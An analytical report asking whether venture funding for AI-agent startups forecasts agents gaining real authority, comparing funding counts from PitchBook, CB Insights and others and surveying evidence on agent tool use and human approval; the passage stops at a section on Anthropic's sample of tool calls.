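# Does venture investment in AI agents predict the deployment of autonomous systems with real authority?

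## What the claim says and why funding might forecast deployment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Since 2023 investors have put fast-growing sums into startups that build agents, mostly as venture funding, which buys shares in young private companies. Many investors and analysts treat this growth as evidence that AI will soon move from writing text to controlling other systems.

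In *2026: This is AGI* (January 2026), Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture firm Sequoia, loosely define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "the ability to figure things out". They called the AI applications of 2023 and 2024 "talkers" and predicted that those of 2026 and 2027 would be "doers", working all day in parallel while a person manages them like a team. In *The dawn of Agents as a Service*, Rastogi, Zec and colleagues (2026) at Citi Ventures, the venture arm of the bank Citi, also expected a shift from assistants that wait for a prompt to agents that work around the clock, and they noted record AI funding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) came closest to inferring deployment from funding, writing in its outlook for the venture industry that AI's large share of venture money "signals sustained investor conviction in AI as a long-term platform shift".

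Investors can be convinced of a shift that has not yet happened, so the inference from funding to deployment needs further support. The strongest argument is that venture investors see young companies' sales figures and talk to their customers before the public can. They risk money on what they learn, and that money then pays for products and sales staff. A surge of funding into agent startups should therefore come some time before a surge of agents doing consequential work on their own.

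The people who make this case have a financial stake in it. Sequoia and Citi Ventures profit when startups they own shares in become more valuable, and a general belief that agents will soon take over office work helps raise their value. Grady and Huang write "We are investors" and then describe agent startups in law, medicine and recruiting as workers that customers can soon hire. Rastogi and colleagues end with a link to their firm's portfolio. This interest alone does not settle whether the forecast is good, because it gives them a reason to be right as well as a reason to talk up the market.

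### How a venture round works

A startup raises money in rounds. In each round it sells new shares to investors at an agreed price, which sets a value for the whole company. For example, investors who pay $20 million for a fifth of a startup value it at $100 million. The startup spends the money over the following months or years. The investors usually get their money back only when the company lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it.

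The OECD policy brief *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes the usual order of funding rounds. A seed round pays for a prototype, Series A pays for developing the product and winning customers, and Series B and later rounds pay for expansion. Analysts call a single round of $100 million or more a mega-round. One example is the $900 million Series C that Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, raised in 2025 at a valuation of $9.9 billion.

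Analysts measure venture funding by deal value, the total money raised in a period, and by deal count, the number of rounds. The two can diverge. In July, the data firm CB Insights (2026) reported that quarterly venture funding had again topped $200 billion while the deal count hit a ten-year low. A round reflects what investors think a company may be worth later, and neither figure measures whether a product works.

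### Generating and operating

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a $60 kettle arrived broken. A chatbot can draft an apology that promises a refund. A clerk then corrects the draft, sends it and refunds the money. The chatbot is only generating, which means producing text, code or images for a person to use. An agent with access to the shop's systems could look up the order, check the returns policy, send the email and issue the refund. The last two steps count as operating because they directly change something in an outside system.

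Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, draws the same distinction between agents' tools. Perception tools read data (the order), reasoning tools analyse it (the policy), and action tools change an outside system (the email and the payment). Researchers don't agree on a definition of an agent, but most include something like action tools. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, included only systems that could make at least three tool calls on their own and had write access to a computer. They explain that the distinction matters for safety because an agent can do harm itself, whereas a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output.

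Much of what investors call "doing" falls short of that threshold. In Grady and Huang's main example, a founder asks an agent to find a head of developer relations. The agent searches LinkedIn, YouTube and Twitter, discards candidates who have just changed jobs, and settles on one person after 31 minutes. It then drafts an email, which the founder still has to send.

### What real authority consists of

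An agent can also operate a system without deciding anything. If the refund agent fills in the payment form but a clerk must approve each payment, the clerk still makes the decision. Real authority here means standing permission to take actions that affect others without a person approving each one first. How much authority an agent has depends on four things.

An agent's authority depends partly on what it can access. A tool that refunds a single order, up to the price paid, lets the agent do only that, while a browser logged in to the shop's payment account lets it do nearly anything a clerk could do there, including sending money to a stranger. Stein calls this range the agent's action space and attributes it to the agent's tools. How far the agent acts without direction depends separately on how someone has configured it.

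That configuration determines whether a person must approve before the agent acts. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that developers choose the level, and that a very capable agent can sit at a low one if it must consult its user before every action. Conversely, an agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has a great deal of autonomy but can do very little.

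Permission can therefore widen with no change in the underlying model. Goldman (2025), in *Agentic AI moves beyond hype*, reports how a vice president of the property company Zillow described this happening with its software for estate agents. The software starts by drafting messages for a person to edit and later takes on tasks such as sending a pre-approval letter or booking a tour. The pace depends partly on when users come to trust it. (Salesforce, which sells agents, sponsored the panel where he spoke.)

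Actions also differ in whether anyone can undo them. The shop may be able to recover a mistaken refund, with some trouble, but it cannot unsend the email. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

The last part is what an error costs. One wrong refund costs the shop $60, but the same mistake across ten thousand orders costs $600,000. Anthropic scored risk and autonomy separately and found that the two can diverge. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored high on autonomy and low on risk, while agents that fetched patients' medical records scored higher on risk and much lower on autonomy.

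Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, similarly tells organisations to judge an agent's risk by the scope of its actions, whether they can be reversed and how autonomous the agent is. Conventus Law's summary of IMDA's framework, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also lists the sensitivity of the domain, which affects how much harm a mistake could do.

Of the four parts, approval determines whether an agent whose actions affect others has real authority. An agent that renames files in a test folder needs no approval, but it has no real authority because its actions affect no one else. The other three parts, reach, reversibility and the consequences of error, determine how much authority an agent has.

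### Why funding and deployment might rise together

Deployment means regular use in real work, not a demonstration, pilot or product announcement. Funding could rise before or alongside deployment for at least four reasons, which differ in how a forecaster can use them.

Venture capital supplies the large upfront sums that firms need to develop, train and deploy AI systems, according to the OECD. If this is the main link between funding and deployment, funding is a useful forecast, and the type of round gives a rough idea of the lead time between a rise in funding and the later rise in deployment. A seed round pays for a prototype, so deployment may be years off, while a Series C usually pays to expand sales of a product that already sells. Funding is a weaker forecast of how much authority agents will have. A startup can hire engineers and salespeople, but a customer, or in some fields a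 regulator, has to give an agent permission to do things like issue refunds. Rastogi and colleagues themselves want agents to have their own narrow, temporary and auditable permissions. More money might speed up the engineering of such controls without persuading a shop to remove its approval step for refunds.

Investors may also see demand early. In that case funding would be a useful forecast of deployment even if the money itself changed nothing. The forecast would then depend on the investors' judgement, and sometimes they openly bet on a change without knowing when it will come. Renbarger (2026), in *Investors Are Betting on Agents That Shop for You*, found most of the activity in tools for a time when customers can trust an agent with a credit card, and said it was an open question how far off that is.

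Investors also treat slow deployment as a reason to invest. At Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), an event for founders in April, Huang declared 2026 the year of agents, while Grady advised founders to exploit the gap between what models can do and what the largest American companies have deployed. PitchBook's *Clash of the Titans* (2026), a note for private investors, reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots failed to speed up revenue and called the shortfall a massive opportunity for new vendors. If both strong and weak deployment attract money, the amount invested is weaker evidence of either.

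A better model can raise both funding and deployment. According to the OECD, venture funding for generative AI firms rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Grady and Huang attribute their optimism about agents to recent advances in models and coding agents. Funding might still rise before deployment, because investors can close a round faster than a bank can rewrite its procedures. But the forecast would depend on the better model, so a rise in funding without a model advance would not predict deployment. Anyone who followed model releases would learn little more from the funding.

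Deployment can also attract funding. Investors told Quartz that they would favour companies that help businesses take AI into production in 2026. In China, investors' criteria changed abruptly. Zhang Hanjing (张含菁, 2026), in *Agent的坠落，只用了一个夏天* ("The fall of agents took only one summer"), reports that in 2025 some agent startups raised money with neither a product nor revenue, and that the number of agent rounds in the first half of 2026 was up 131% on a year earlier. By August investors were asking founders how many users they had, how many would pay, and what would happen if a model maker built the same thing. The same sum therefore meant different things a year apart. A round raised under the newer criteria mostly confirms deployment that has already happened, and although it may pay for further deployment, it gives no early warning.

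A correlation between past funding and later activity does not show which of these explanations holds, and it can depend on the statistical model used. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that venture funding is associated with a higher hiring index the next year in one model but not in others. The dates of funding and deployment are more useful for telling the explanations apart, as are comparisons between funded and unfunded agents built on similar AI models.

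### Three questions and a way to score the cases

People who say that funding predicts deployment may mean that it predicts regular use of agents, or that it predicts agents being given authority. A shop that uses an agent every day to draft refund emails for its clerks has regular use, but the agent holds no authority. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) treat AI investment as a broad sign of where capital is going and state that they do not directly measure full delegation to agents.

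The funded firms may not be the ones that deploy the agents. Large technology companies can pay for agents out of their profits, and the OECD warns that venture figures leave out such internal spending. CB Insights describes Google, Microsoft and Amazon as dividing the agent market between them. Zhang reports that in China, Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy drew about 21 million desktop visits in June 2026, shortly before investors became less keen on agent startups. If the shop gets its refund agent from such a company, agents have spread, but the startups' investors may have been wrong about who would benefit.

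Six cases offer dates to test the claim against: self-driving cars, the agent startup Adept, coding agents, customer-service agents, the agent OpenClaw, which spread without venture funding, and prescription renewals by an AI system in Utah. For each, three dates matter:

- the first large funding round;
- the funding peak so far;
- the first routine consequential action without prior human approval.

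"Routine" rules out demonstrations and one-off trials. For the refund agent, the third date would be the day it began issuing refunds as a normal part of the shop's service, with no clerk approving each payment. The lead time for authority is the time from the first large round to that day. A funding peak well after that day suggests that deployment attracted much of the money.

A case is a hit if funding rose and the funded firms' systems then gained real authority. It is a false alarm if funding rose and they did not, and a miss if systems gained real authority without a prior rise in funding. A startup that raised $150 million and closed with its agent still drafting emails would be a false alarm, even if a large company's agent was issuing refunds by then. A hit does not prove that the funding caused the gain in authority, since a better AI model could have led first to the funding and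 then to the authority.

Two cautions apply to the scores. Almost any forecast comes true eventually if it has no time limit, so a hit after fifteen years is much less useful to a forecaster than a hit after two. The six cases also include no technology that attracted little money and then gained no authority, which would count in the forecast's favour too. The cases can therefore show how funding succeeds or fails as a signal, but we can't calculate a success rate from them.

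## How much venture money has gone into AI-agent startups, and how it is counted

The fullest count of money for agent startups comes from PitchBook, which sells data on private companies. In *Agentic AI*, its analysts Zabelin and Allaway (2026) found that these startups raised $24.2 billion in 1,311 rounds in 2025, about a tenth of the $244 billion that PitchBook recorded for all AI startups that year (quoted in MUFG's *The AI Weekly*, 2026). Other published totals for agent startups in 2025 range from $2.3 billion to $48.1 billion, largely because publishers disagree about which companies make agents.

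Zabelin and Allaway write that companies are moving agents from experiments into regular use and that investment is following. If they are right, the 2025 total reflects a change already under way, and a forecaster would have to look for early signs of it in the smaller sums invested in 2023 and 2024.

### How a round enters a database

No public register lists venture rounds, so PitchBook, Crunchbase and CB Insights, the firms behind most published totals, compile their data from press releases, news reports, regulatory filings and what startups and investors tell them. In the United States, for example, a company that sells shares privately usually files a short notice with the securities regulator within 15 days of the first sale. The OECD uses data from another such firm, Preqin, and identifies AI companies partly by keywords in their descriptions. The accounting firm KPMG uses PitchBook's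 data, so its totals are not an independent check on PitchBook's.

Databases often list a funding round without its size. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) gives a total of $470.2 billion for 2025 and an average deal of $23.5 million, which implies about 20,000 deals, yet CB Insights counted 33,532. The other 13,500 or so most likely have no known amount, in which case they add to the deal count but not to deal value.

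PitchBook and CB Insights record different sums even for the largest and best-known rounds. PitchBook's list of the biggest American rounds of early 2026, reported in GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*, has $20 billion for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. CB Insights has $7.5 billion, but it counts only sales of shares, so the rest may be debt. PitchBook also lists a $7 billion financing for the data company Databricks. That financing is not among CB Insights' ten largest rounds for the same quarter, the smallest of which was $1.4 billion, so CB Insights either dated it to another quarter or did not count it as a venture round.

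Large rounds are also hard to date because the money often arrives in instalments. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report on American venture capital by PitchBook and the industry's trade association, reports that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round of spring 2026, so the headline figure overstated the new money. CB Insights appears to count the full amount, since its total for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026 equals the sum of the company's two headline rounds.

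These choices change the totals by tens of billions of dollars. For the first quarter of 2026, KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) reports $330.9 billion of venture investment worldwide, while CB Insights reports $285.5 billion. For the third quarter, CB Insights has the higher total, $187.2 billion, compared with $170.9 billion from KPMG, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), and $159 billion from Crunchbase. No fixed correction converts one firm's figures into another's, and a trend that mixes figures from two firms may be meaningless.

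Counting investment by sector also requires deciding what each company does. PitchBook gives a company several labels at once. It files the payments company Stripe under AI, financial technology, mobile and software, and the robotaxi company Waymo under AI, autonomous cars, mobility and mobile. A dollar raised by Stripe therefore counts toward both AI and financial technology, and sector totals add up to more than the whole market.

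### Errors and later revisions

Researchers have checked venture databases against records of actual deals. *How Well Do Venture Capital Databases Reflect Actual Investments?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2002) compared the contracts for 143 financings with the entries for the same rounds in Venture Economics and VentureOne, the two databases that finance researchers then relied on. VentureOne was more complete and less biased. *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases* (Retterath and Braun, 2020) compared eight databases with verified information on 339 rounds raised by 108 companies. VentureSource, PitchBook and Crunchbase had the best coverage and the fewest errors.

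Studies that found PitchBook accurate checked facts that can be verified from deal documents, such as how much an investor paid and when. Those documents don't establish whether a company's product is an agent, so the studies provide little evidence that PitchBook's total for agent startups is accurate.

The databases also revise their figures after publication. PitchBook warns in its *Emerging Tech Indicator* series that it continuously adjusts past data, which makes new reports hard to compare with old ones. CB Insights' deal counts show how large such revisions can be. In spring 2026, CB Insights reported 6,599 deals for the first quarter, the lowest number since 2016. In October, the Russian newspaper Kommersant published CB Insights' figures for the first nine months of the year in *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) ("Global venture capital hits a record"). The total was almost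 23,500 deals, including 6,900 in the third quarter and, calculated from the reported change, about 8,000 in the second. That leaves roughly 8,500 for the first quarter, nearly 30% more than CB Insights first reported.

The total value of those deals hardly changed. The same arithmetic gives about $291 billion for the first quarter, compared with $285.5 billion in the original report. News of a billion-dollar round appears the day it closes, while a $2 million seed round may take months to become public, and adding two thousand small rounds barely changes the total.

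Deal-making therefore tends to look as if it has collapsed in the newest quarter. In its recap of 2025, CB Insights reported that deals had fallen 17% that year. One quarter later, its figures put that fall at 11%. It now reports that deals in January to September 2026 were down 18% from the same months of 2025. If the third-quarter count is later revised up by 30%, as the first-quarter count was, the fall will again shrink to about 11%.

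PitchBook tries to correct for the reporting delay by adding an estimate of the rounds it has not yet heard about, and it finds no fall in US deals. It counts 15,407 in 2024, 16,348 in 2025 and 9,646 in the first half of 2026. It also expects a record number of companies to raise their first venture round this year. Part of the difference between the two firms' counts may be real, since CB Insights includes Asia and Europe. But support for the common claim that AI money is going to fewer and fewer companies depends heavily on which firm's count one uses.

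Deal values sometimes change considerably after they are first reported. PitchBook's first look at 2025, reported in GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*, put American deal value $18.8 billion below the 2021 record. By mid-2026, the gap had grown to about $39 billion.

### Agent funding since 2023

The published figures on funding for AI-agent startups cannot be combined into one series, and they differ even on whether funding rose or fell in 2024.

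Garfinkle (2024), in *For AI agent startups, deal count is up 81.4% year over year*, reported early PitchBook figures in Fortune. PitchBook counted 156 deals over the previous twelve months, an 81.4% rise that implies about 86 in the twelve months before. Funding fell 27.2% over the same period, from about $11.3 billion to $8.2 billion. In its March 2025 map of the agent market, CB Insights put agent funding at $3.8 billion for 2024, nearly three times the 2023 total.

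PitchBook's count included OpenAI, while CB Insights' total was too small to have included it. In January 2023 Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI. If PitchBook counted that sum as agent funding, the other companies in its count raised little more than $1 billion that year, and without the deal the 27% fall would be a steep rise. An investor who used PitchBook's total in September 2024 to gauge interest in agents would have concluded that interest was falling, just before the largest increase on record.

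The investment group Prosus and the data firm Dealroom counted $2.8 billion in venture capital for agentic AI startups in the first half of 2025, according to Entrepreneur India's *Global Venture Capital Flows Into Agentic AI Startups Reach USD 2.8 Bn* (2025). CB Insights found that agent markets led AI deal activity in the third quarter, even though the total number of AI deals fell by 22%, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Funding on Track to Double 2024’s Record Total of $108B*. PitchBook counted $24.2 billion for the full year.

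The 2025 total and its 1,311 deals are not comparable with the $8.2 billion and 156 deals of 2024, because PitchBook changed the category between the two reports. The earlier report covered "LLM agents", meaning agents built on large language models, and included the model makers OpenAI and Cohere. The later one covers companies that sell agents for a particular market, and it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Glean, which makes a search tool and assistant for offices. Under the later definition, the 2025 total equals just under 73% of the roughly $33 billion that the same group of companies raised from 2015 to 2024. That is far above the average for those ten years, though some of the companies did not exist for most of the period.

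The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Zhang's count of Chinese agent rounds was up 131% in the first half of the year, which suggests that the number of deals is still growing. Small trackers give dollar totals, but their totals for 2025 differ by a factor of twenty, so their 2026 figures are weak evidence.

### Why totals for 2025 run from $2 billion to $48 billion

At the low end, AIM Research's *Global Funding Landscape for Agentic AI Startups 2025* (2025) puts funding for agent startups at about $2.3 billion, in an edition dated November 10, before the year ended. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the agentic AI market?* puts it at $2.9 billion. At the high end, NeuronFeed's *Best AI Agents Tools* (2026), a page in an online directory of AI products, gives $48.1 billion. None of the three reliably measures the size of the market, and NeuronFeed's page gives two different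 figures for the number of agent startups it tracks, 452 and 132. But the lists behind the totals show what each publisher chose to include.

| Count for 2025 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AIM Research | $2.3 billion | "Autonomous and reasoning-driven" products, to early November |
| New Market Pitch | $2.9 billion | 50 disclosed rounds by "pure-play" agent companies |
| Zabelin and Allaway | $24.2 billion | 1,311 rounds by companies selling agents for a defined market, without OpenAI, Anthropic and Glean |
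| NeuronFeed | $48.1 billion | Agent startups together with model developers such as xAI and Mistral |
| Zabelin and Allaway, with OpenAI and Anthropic added | about $81 billion | The $24.2 billion above plus the two companies' announced rounds |

The gap between $2.9 billion and $24.2 billion comes from the number of companies. New Market Pitch's rounds average $58 million and PitchBook's average $18 million, so the smaller list seems to include mainly large, well-publicised rounds. If PitchBook's data includes all 50, its other 1,261 rounds total $21.3 billion, or about $17 million each.

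New Market Pitch and PitchBook define AI agents in nearly the same way, but New Market Pitch counted 50 rounds and PitchBook counted 1,311. New Market Pitch's *Agentic AI Startup Funding 2025-2026* counts companies whose software turns a user's goal into a multi-step plan and acts through tools. PitchBook counts systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks across different tools, with limited human intervention. The totals evidently depend more on how many companies an analyst examines, and how generously, than on the wording of the definition.

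Most of the gap between PitchBook and NeuronFeed comes from companies that develop AI models. xAI has raised $56 billion since its founding in 2023, which is 42% of the $134.5 billion that NeuronFeed attributes to agent startups over all years. Adding three other model developers, Mistral, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, brings the share to 56%. Databricks, which sells infrastructure for storing and analysing data, adds another 8%. Copilots, which are assistants that help a person write or organise work, add little, with Grammarly, Notion and Jasper together making up about 1%. If the shares for 2025 resembled those for all years, removing all these companies would cut NeuronFeed's 2025 total from $48.1 billion to about $17 billion, below PitchBook's figure.

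The total depends most on whether it includes OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it had raised $40 billion, and Anthropic announced rounds of $3.5 billion in March and $13 billion in September. Adding these rounds to PitchBook's count would more than triple it, to about $81 billion.

Neither choice is clearly right. Both companies sell agents, and many startups build agents on the two companies' models, so a count without them omits some of the most widely used agents. But much of their money goes to training models and computing power, and they do not publish how much they spend on agents. PitchBook left them out because companies of that size would distort comparisons between the valuations of ordinary startups. For forecasting, a count without them has the clear advantage that it cannot jump by $40 billion because one company closed a round.

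### Old software under a new name

A company can also be counted as an agent company because it has relabelled its products. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors of agentic AI were real. It said the rest were "agent washing", which means renaming existing products, such as chatbots, assistants and tools that automate fixed office routines, without giving them any substantial ability to act as agents. Gartner's press release did not explain how it tested the vendors, so the number is best read as one firm's judgement. PitchBook counted 1,311 rounds in the same year. Even if every vendor Gartner considered real had raised money twice that year, they would account for only about a fifth of those rounds.

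NeuronFeed's directory includes several older companies. DataRobot, founded in 2012 to automate statistical modelling, now describes itself as a platform for an "agent workforce". Grammarly dates from 2009 and Notion from 2013. These companies may well have added working agents to their products, but the directory counts all the money they have ever raised, and investors invested most of it for other purposes.

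Relabelling a company also changes the totals for past years, because databases usually label companies rather than individual rounds. Once an analyst marks a company as an agent startup, its earlier rounds count as agent funding too. NeuronFeed shows $312 million of agent funding in 2018, and PitchBook's cumulative total goes back to 2015, long before anyone sold agents built on language models. This backfilling makes growth look slower than it was, because it adds money to the early years. Relabelling has the opposite effect when a company raises money shortly after changing its description, because the round adds to the current year's total even if the company's software can do nothing new.

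Labels are even less reliable for judging how much authority a system has. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the agentic AI market* puts Genie AI, which helps lawyers draft and negotiate contracts and appears to mostly generate text, in the same table as Sierra, whose customer-service agents carry out actions in a company's systems. The list also includes firms that sell only the computing environments in which agents run. An analyst can usually learn from a company's description whether its software can issue a refund, but rarely whether any customer lets it do so without approval. Even PitchBook's phrase "limited human intervention" could apply in either case.

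### The AI boom around the agents

AI startups as a whole raised far more in 2026 than in any earlier year. PitchBook's *2026年第一季度AI风险投资趋势* ("AI venture trends in the first quarter of 2026") recorded $255.5 billion in the first quarter alone, more than in all of 2025. CB Insights counted $495.5 billion for January to September, 2.8 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Total venture funding over those nine months was $698.3 billion.

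CB Insights and Crunchbase report similar totals for AI venture funding in the third quarter, $103.3 billion and $102 billion respectively, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Their totals for funding outside AI differ much more, so AI's share of all venture money was 64% by Crunchbase's count and 55% by CB Insights'.

Over the nine months, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic raised $95 billion. Together they received 46% of all AI funding and about a third of all venture funding. Other AI startups raised $268.5 billion. In the same months of 2025, all AI startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had raised about $177 billion, so funding for the others grew by at least half.

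Removing the two companies lowers the totals and reverses the 2026 trend. The table uses CB Insights' figures for all venture funding. The totals for the first two quarters are calculated backward from the changes Kommersant reported.

| Quarter of 2026 | All venture funding | Without OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First | $291 billion | $139 billion |
| Second | $220 billion | $155 billion |
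| Third | $187 billion | $177 billion |

Total venture funding fell by 36% between the first quarter and the third, but without the two companies it rose by 27%. Funding for AI startups averaged $196 billion a quarter in the first half of the year and dropped to $103 billion in the third quarter. Without the two companies, it rose from an average of $88 billion to $93 billion. Total AI funding fell because those companies had finished raising money for the time being, so someone using it in October 2026 to forecast deployment would have wrongly expected a sharp slowdown.

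Venture funding is concentrated even without the two largest companies. In the third quarter, 299 mega-rounds raised $149.2 billion, about 80% of all venture funding, while the other roughly 6,600 deals raised $38 billion. Crunchbase counted a record 27 rounds of $1 billion or more. Databricks raised $5 billion, as did Safe Superintelligence, a research company with no product on sale.

Venture funding outside mega-rounds has hardly changed during the boom, and the growth that makes headlines came from larger rounds. CB Insights puts funding outside mega-rounds at $38 billion to $43 billion in every quarter from the start of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026, and the third-quarter figure is about the same. PitchBook's American data show a similar pattern, with rounds below $100 million raising about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026.

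Most agent rounds must be small, since they averaged $18 million in 2025. Small agent startups have therefore probably grown at the expense of other small startups rather than through a general increase in funding. That makes agent funding somewhat more informative than the AI total, because investors with a roughly fixed sum for ordinary rounds chose agents over other investments. The market-wide record of 2026 is also weak evidence about agents, since most of that money went to model developers, data centres, robots and other capital-intensive businesses.

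### Anthropic's listing and the fall in AI shares

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 and raised about $81 billion (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Venture databases do not count that money as venture funding because it came from the stock market. They record the listing as an exit, the point at which a startup stops being a private company. If Anthropic had raised the same sum from private investors, the databases would have counted it as a single fourth-quarter round, almost four fifths as large as the total all AI startups raised in the third quarter.

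Anthropic's earlier rounds stay in the data, so the series will contain $95 billion from Anthropic for the first nine months of 2026 and, unless it sells shares privately again, nothing afterwards. Next year's AI total could fall by that amount even if investors gave Anthropic as much money as before. Other large companies are leaving the private market too. PitchBook-NVCA report that xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX, which has since listed, and that OpenAI has filed confidentially to list. They expect fewer giant rounds for a while as a result.

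An analyst can repair the break by removing Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI from every year, which gives a lower but consistent series, or by adding the money they raise on the stock market to the venture totals. Removing them is simpler and suits a question about startups. PitchBook's agent count already leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, so the listing does not affect it. SpaceX's announced $60 billion purchase of the coding-agent company Cursor might affect the agent figures more. After the purchase, any money SpaceX puts into Cursor will be internal spending, which venture databases do not record.

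The listing came during a sharp fall in the share prices of AI companies. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5 (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*). Private rounds have no daily price, so the effect on startups is slower and harder to observe. The effect on venture funding has not yet been measured, because the third-quarter counts end in September and the data firms will not publish their fourth-quarter counts until January.

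By late October, the strain was clearest among companies that borrow to build data centres. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, summarised reporting that the bonds of one, CoreWeave, were yielding 15% and that another, Firmus, had withdrawn its plan to list. Those companies depend on lenders and the stock market, whereas most agent startups depend on venture funds. These funds have usually collected their investors' commitments in advance, so they can keep investing for some time after share prices fall.

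Startups that raised money at high valuations are more exposed. PitchBook-NVCA warned in the summer that such companies must grow fast or accept a lower price in their next round, and that a market so reliant on one theme risks a broad correction. A fall in listed shares makes lower prices more likely, since investors value a startup partly by what the stock market would pay for it later. But investors and founders often agree terms weeks before a round closes, so even the January figures will include many rounds priced before the fall.

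## How much authority deployed AI agents have, and how it is measured

In the records available to researchers in early 2026, software work was by far the largest use of AI agents, a person usually seemed to be involved, and agents rarely took irreversible actions. Those records cover only part of what agents do, and no organisation publishes a regular measure of agents' authority to compare with PitchBook's count of their funding. Researchers have instead studied the tools developers download for agents, the actions agents take, the approval rules in products, how long agents run, and managers' survey answers.

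### The tools agents can use

A shop's AI agent can issue a refund only if someone gives it a tool to do so. Many developers supply such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server is a small program that offers agents one or more tools, such as reading a calendar or sending a payment. Developers publish thousands of these servers openly, and Stein used them to track what agents can do.

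Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and that at least one user had starred, then added the entries in Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. Developers created them between November 2024, when the protocol came out, and February 2026.

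Claude Sonnet 4.5 also read each tool's description and labelled it as a perception, reasoning or action tool. As a check, fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time, so perhaps a fifth of the labels are open to dispute.

Of the published tools, 36% were action tools and 51% were perception tools. Stein had monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers, from the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Weighted by these downloads, the share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from servers that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

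Stein's blog post about the same study gives the starting share as 24% instead of 27%. Neither version explains the difference, but the blog post most likely uses an earlier version of the data, since other figures also differ slightly. For example, the paper detects help from AI coding tools in 28% of servers and the blog post in 29%. Small corrections could easily change the starting share because the protocol was new and had few downloads. Even in January 2025 there were only about 80,000, compared with 14 million in February 2026.

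Thirteen popular servers also have a large effect on the result, because they account for 79% of downloads from the JavaScript library. Download counts don't show which tools people use, so Stein treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has 20 tools that click or type and five that read the page, each download adds 20 uses to the action total and five to the perception total, even if the agent only reads pages. The 65% figure is therefore better evidence of what popular servers make possible than of what agents mostly do.

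Payment tools are closer to real authority. The paper counts 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The blog post's count, which stops a month earlier, rises from 46 to over 1,200. Payment servers seem to have grown about as fast as agent tools overall, which increased from roughly 4,900 to 177,000 in the thirteen months to February 2026. Many of the payment servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

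A published payment server shows only that a developer wrote one. A shop that wanted its agent to issue refunds would still have to install the server, connect its own payment account and decide whether a clerk must approve each refund.

Stein also matched tools to occupations to estimate how much is at stake when agents act. In a US government survey, workers in each occupation rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools belong to occupations in the middle of that scale, such as computer systems administration. Finance has more action tools than expected for an occupation with such high stakes. In other high-stakes occupations, tools tend to support the less serious tasks. For instance, medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

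### Why downloads are not use

The package libraries record a download each time a computer fetches a copy. A developer who sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine every morning adds a download each time. Downloads don't increase when an office's staff all use a ready-made connector inside a chatbot, or when a company reaches a server over the internet without installing it. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones companies use in routine work.

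Some companies can count calls, or single uses of a tool. Composio, which sells connections between agents and other software, reports that 93% of its agents' calls only read data. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira, reports that nearly a third of the calls on its server write data. Composio's figure covers agents that use its connections to reach other companies' software. Atlassian's covers agents that its customers use with Atlassian products, where much of the work is creating and updating tickets. Neither group represents agents in general, but at both companies the share of calls that write data is far below the 65% that Stein found for downloads.

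Agents can act often even when only a small share of their calls write data, because they usually have to read several things before they change anything. The refund agent might read the customer's message, look up the order, check the returns policy and then pay the refund. Only one of those four calls writes data, but every case ends in a payment. At Composio's ratio, agents write data about once in every fourteen calls. Each write also counts equally, whether it adds a comment to a ticket or deletes a whole project.

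### What agents did in a million calls

The most detailed evidence on approval comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to run their own software on Claude models. Claude then read each call and the surrounding conversation and judged, among other things, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible.

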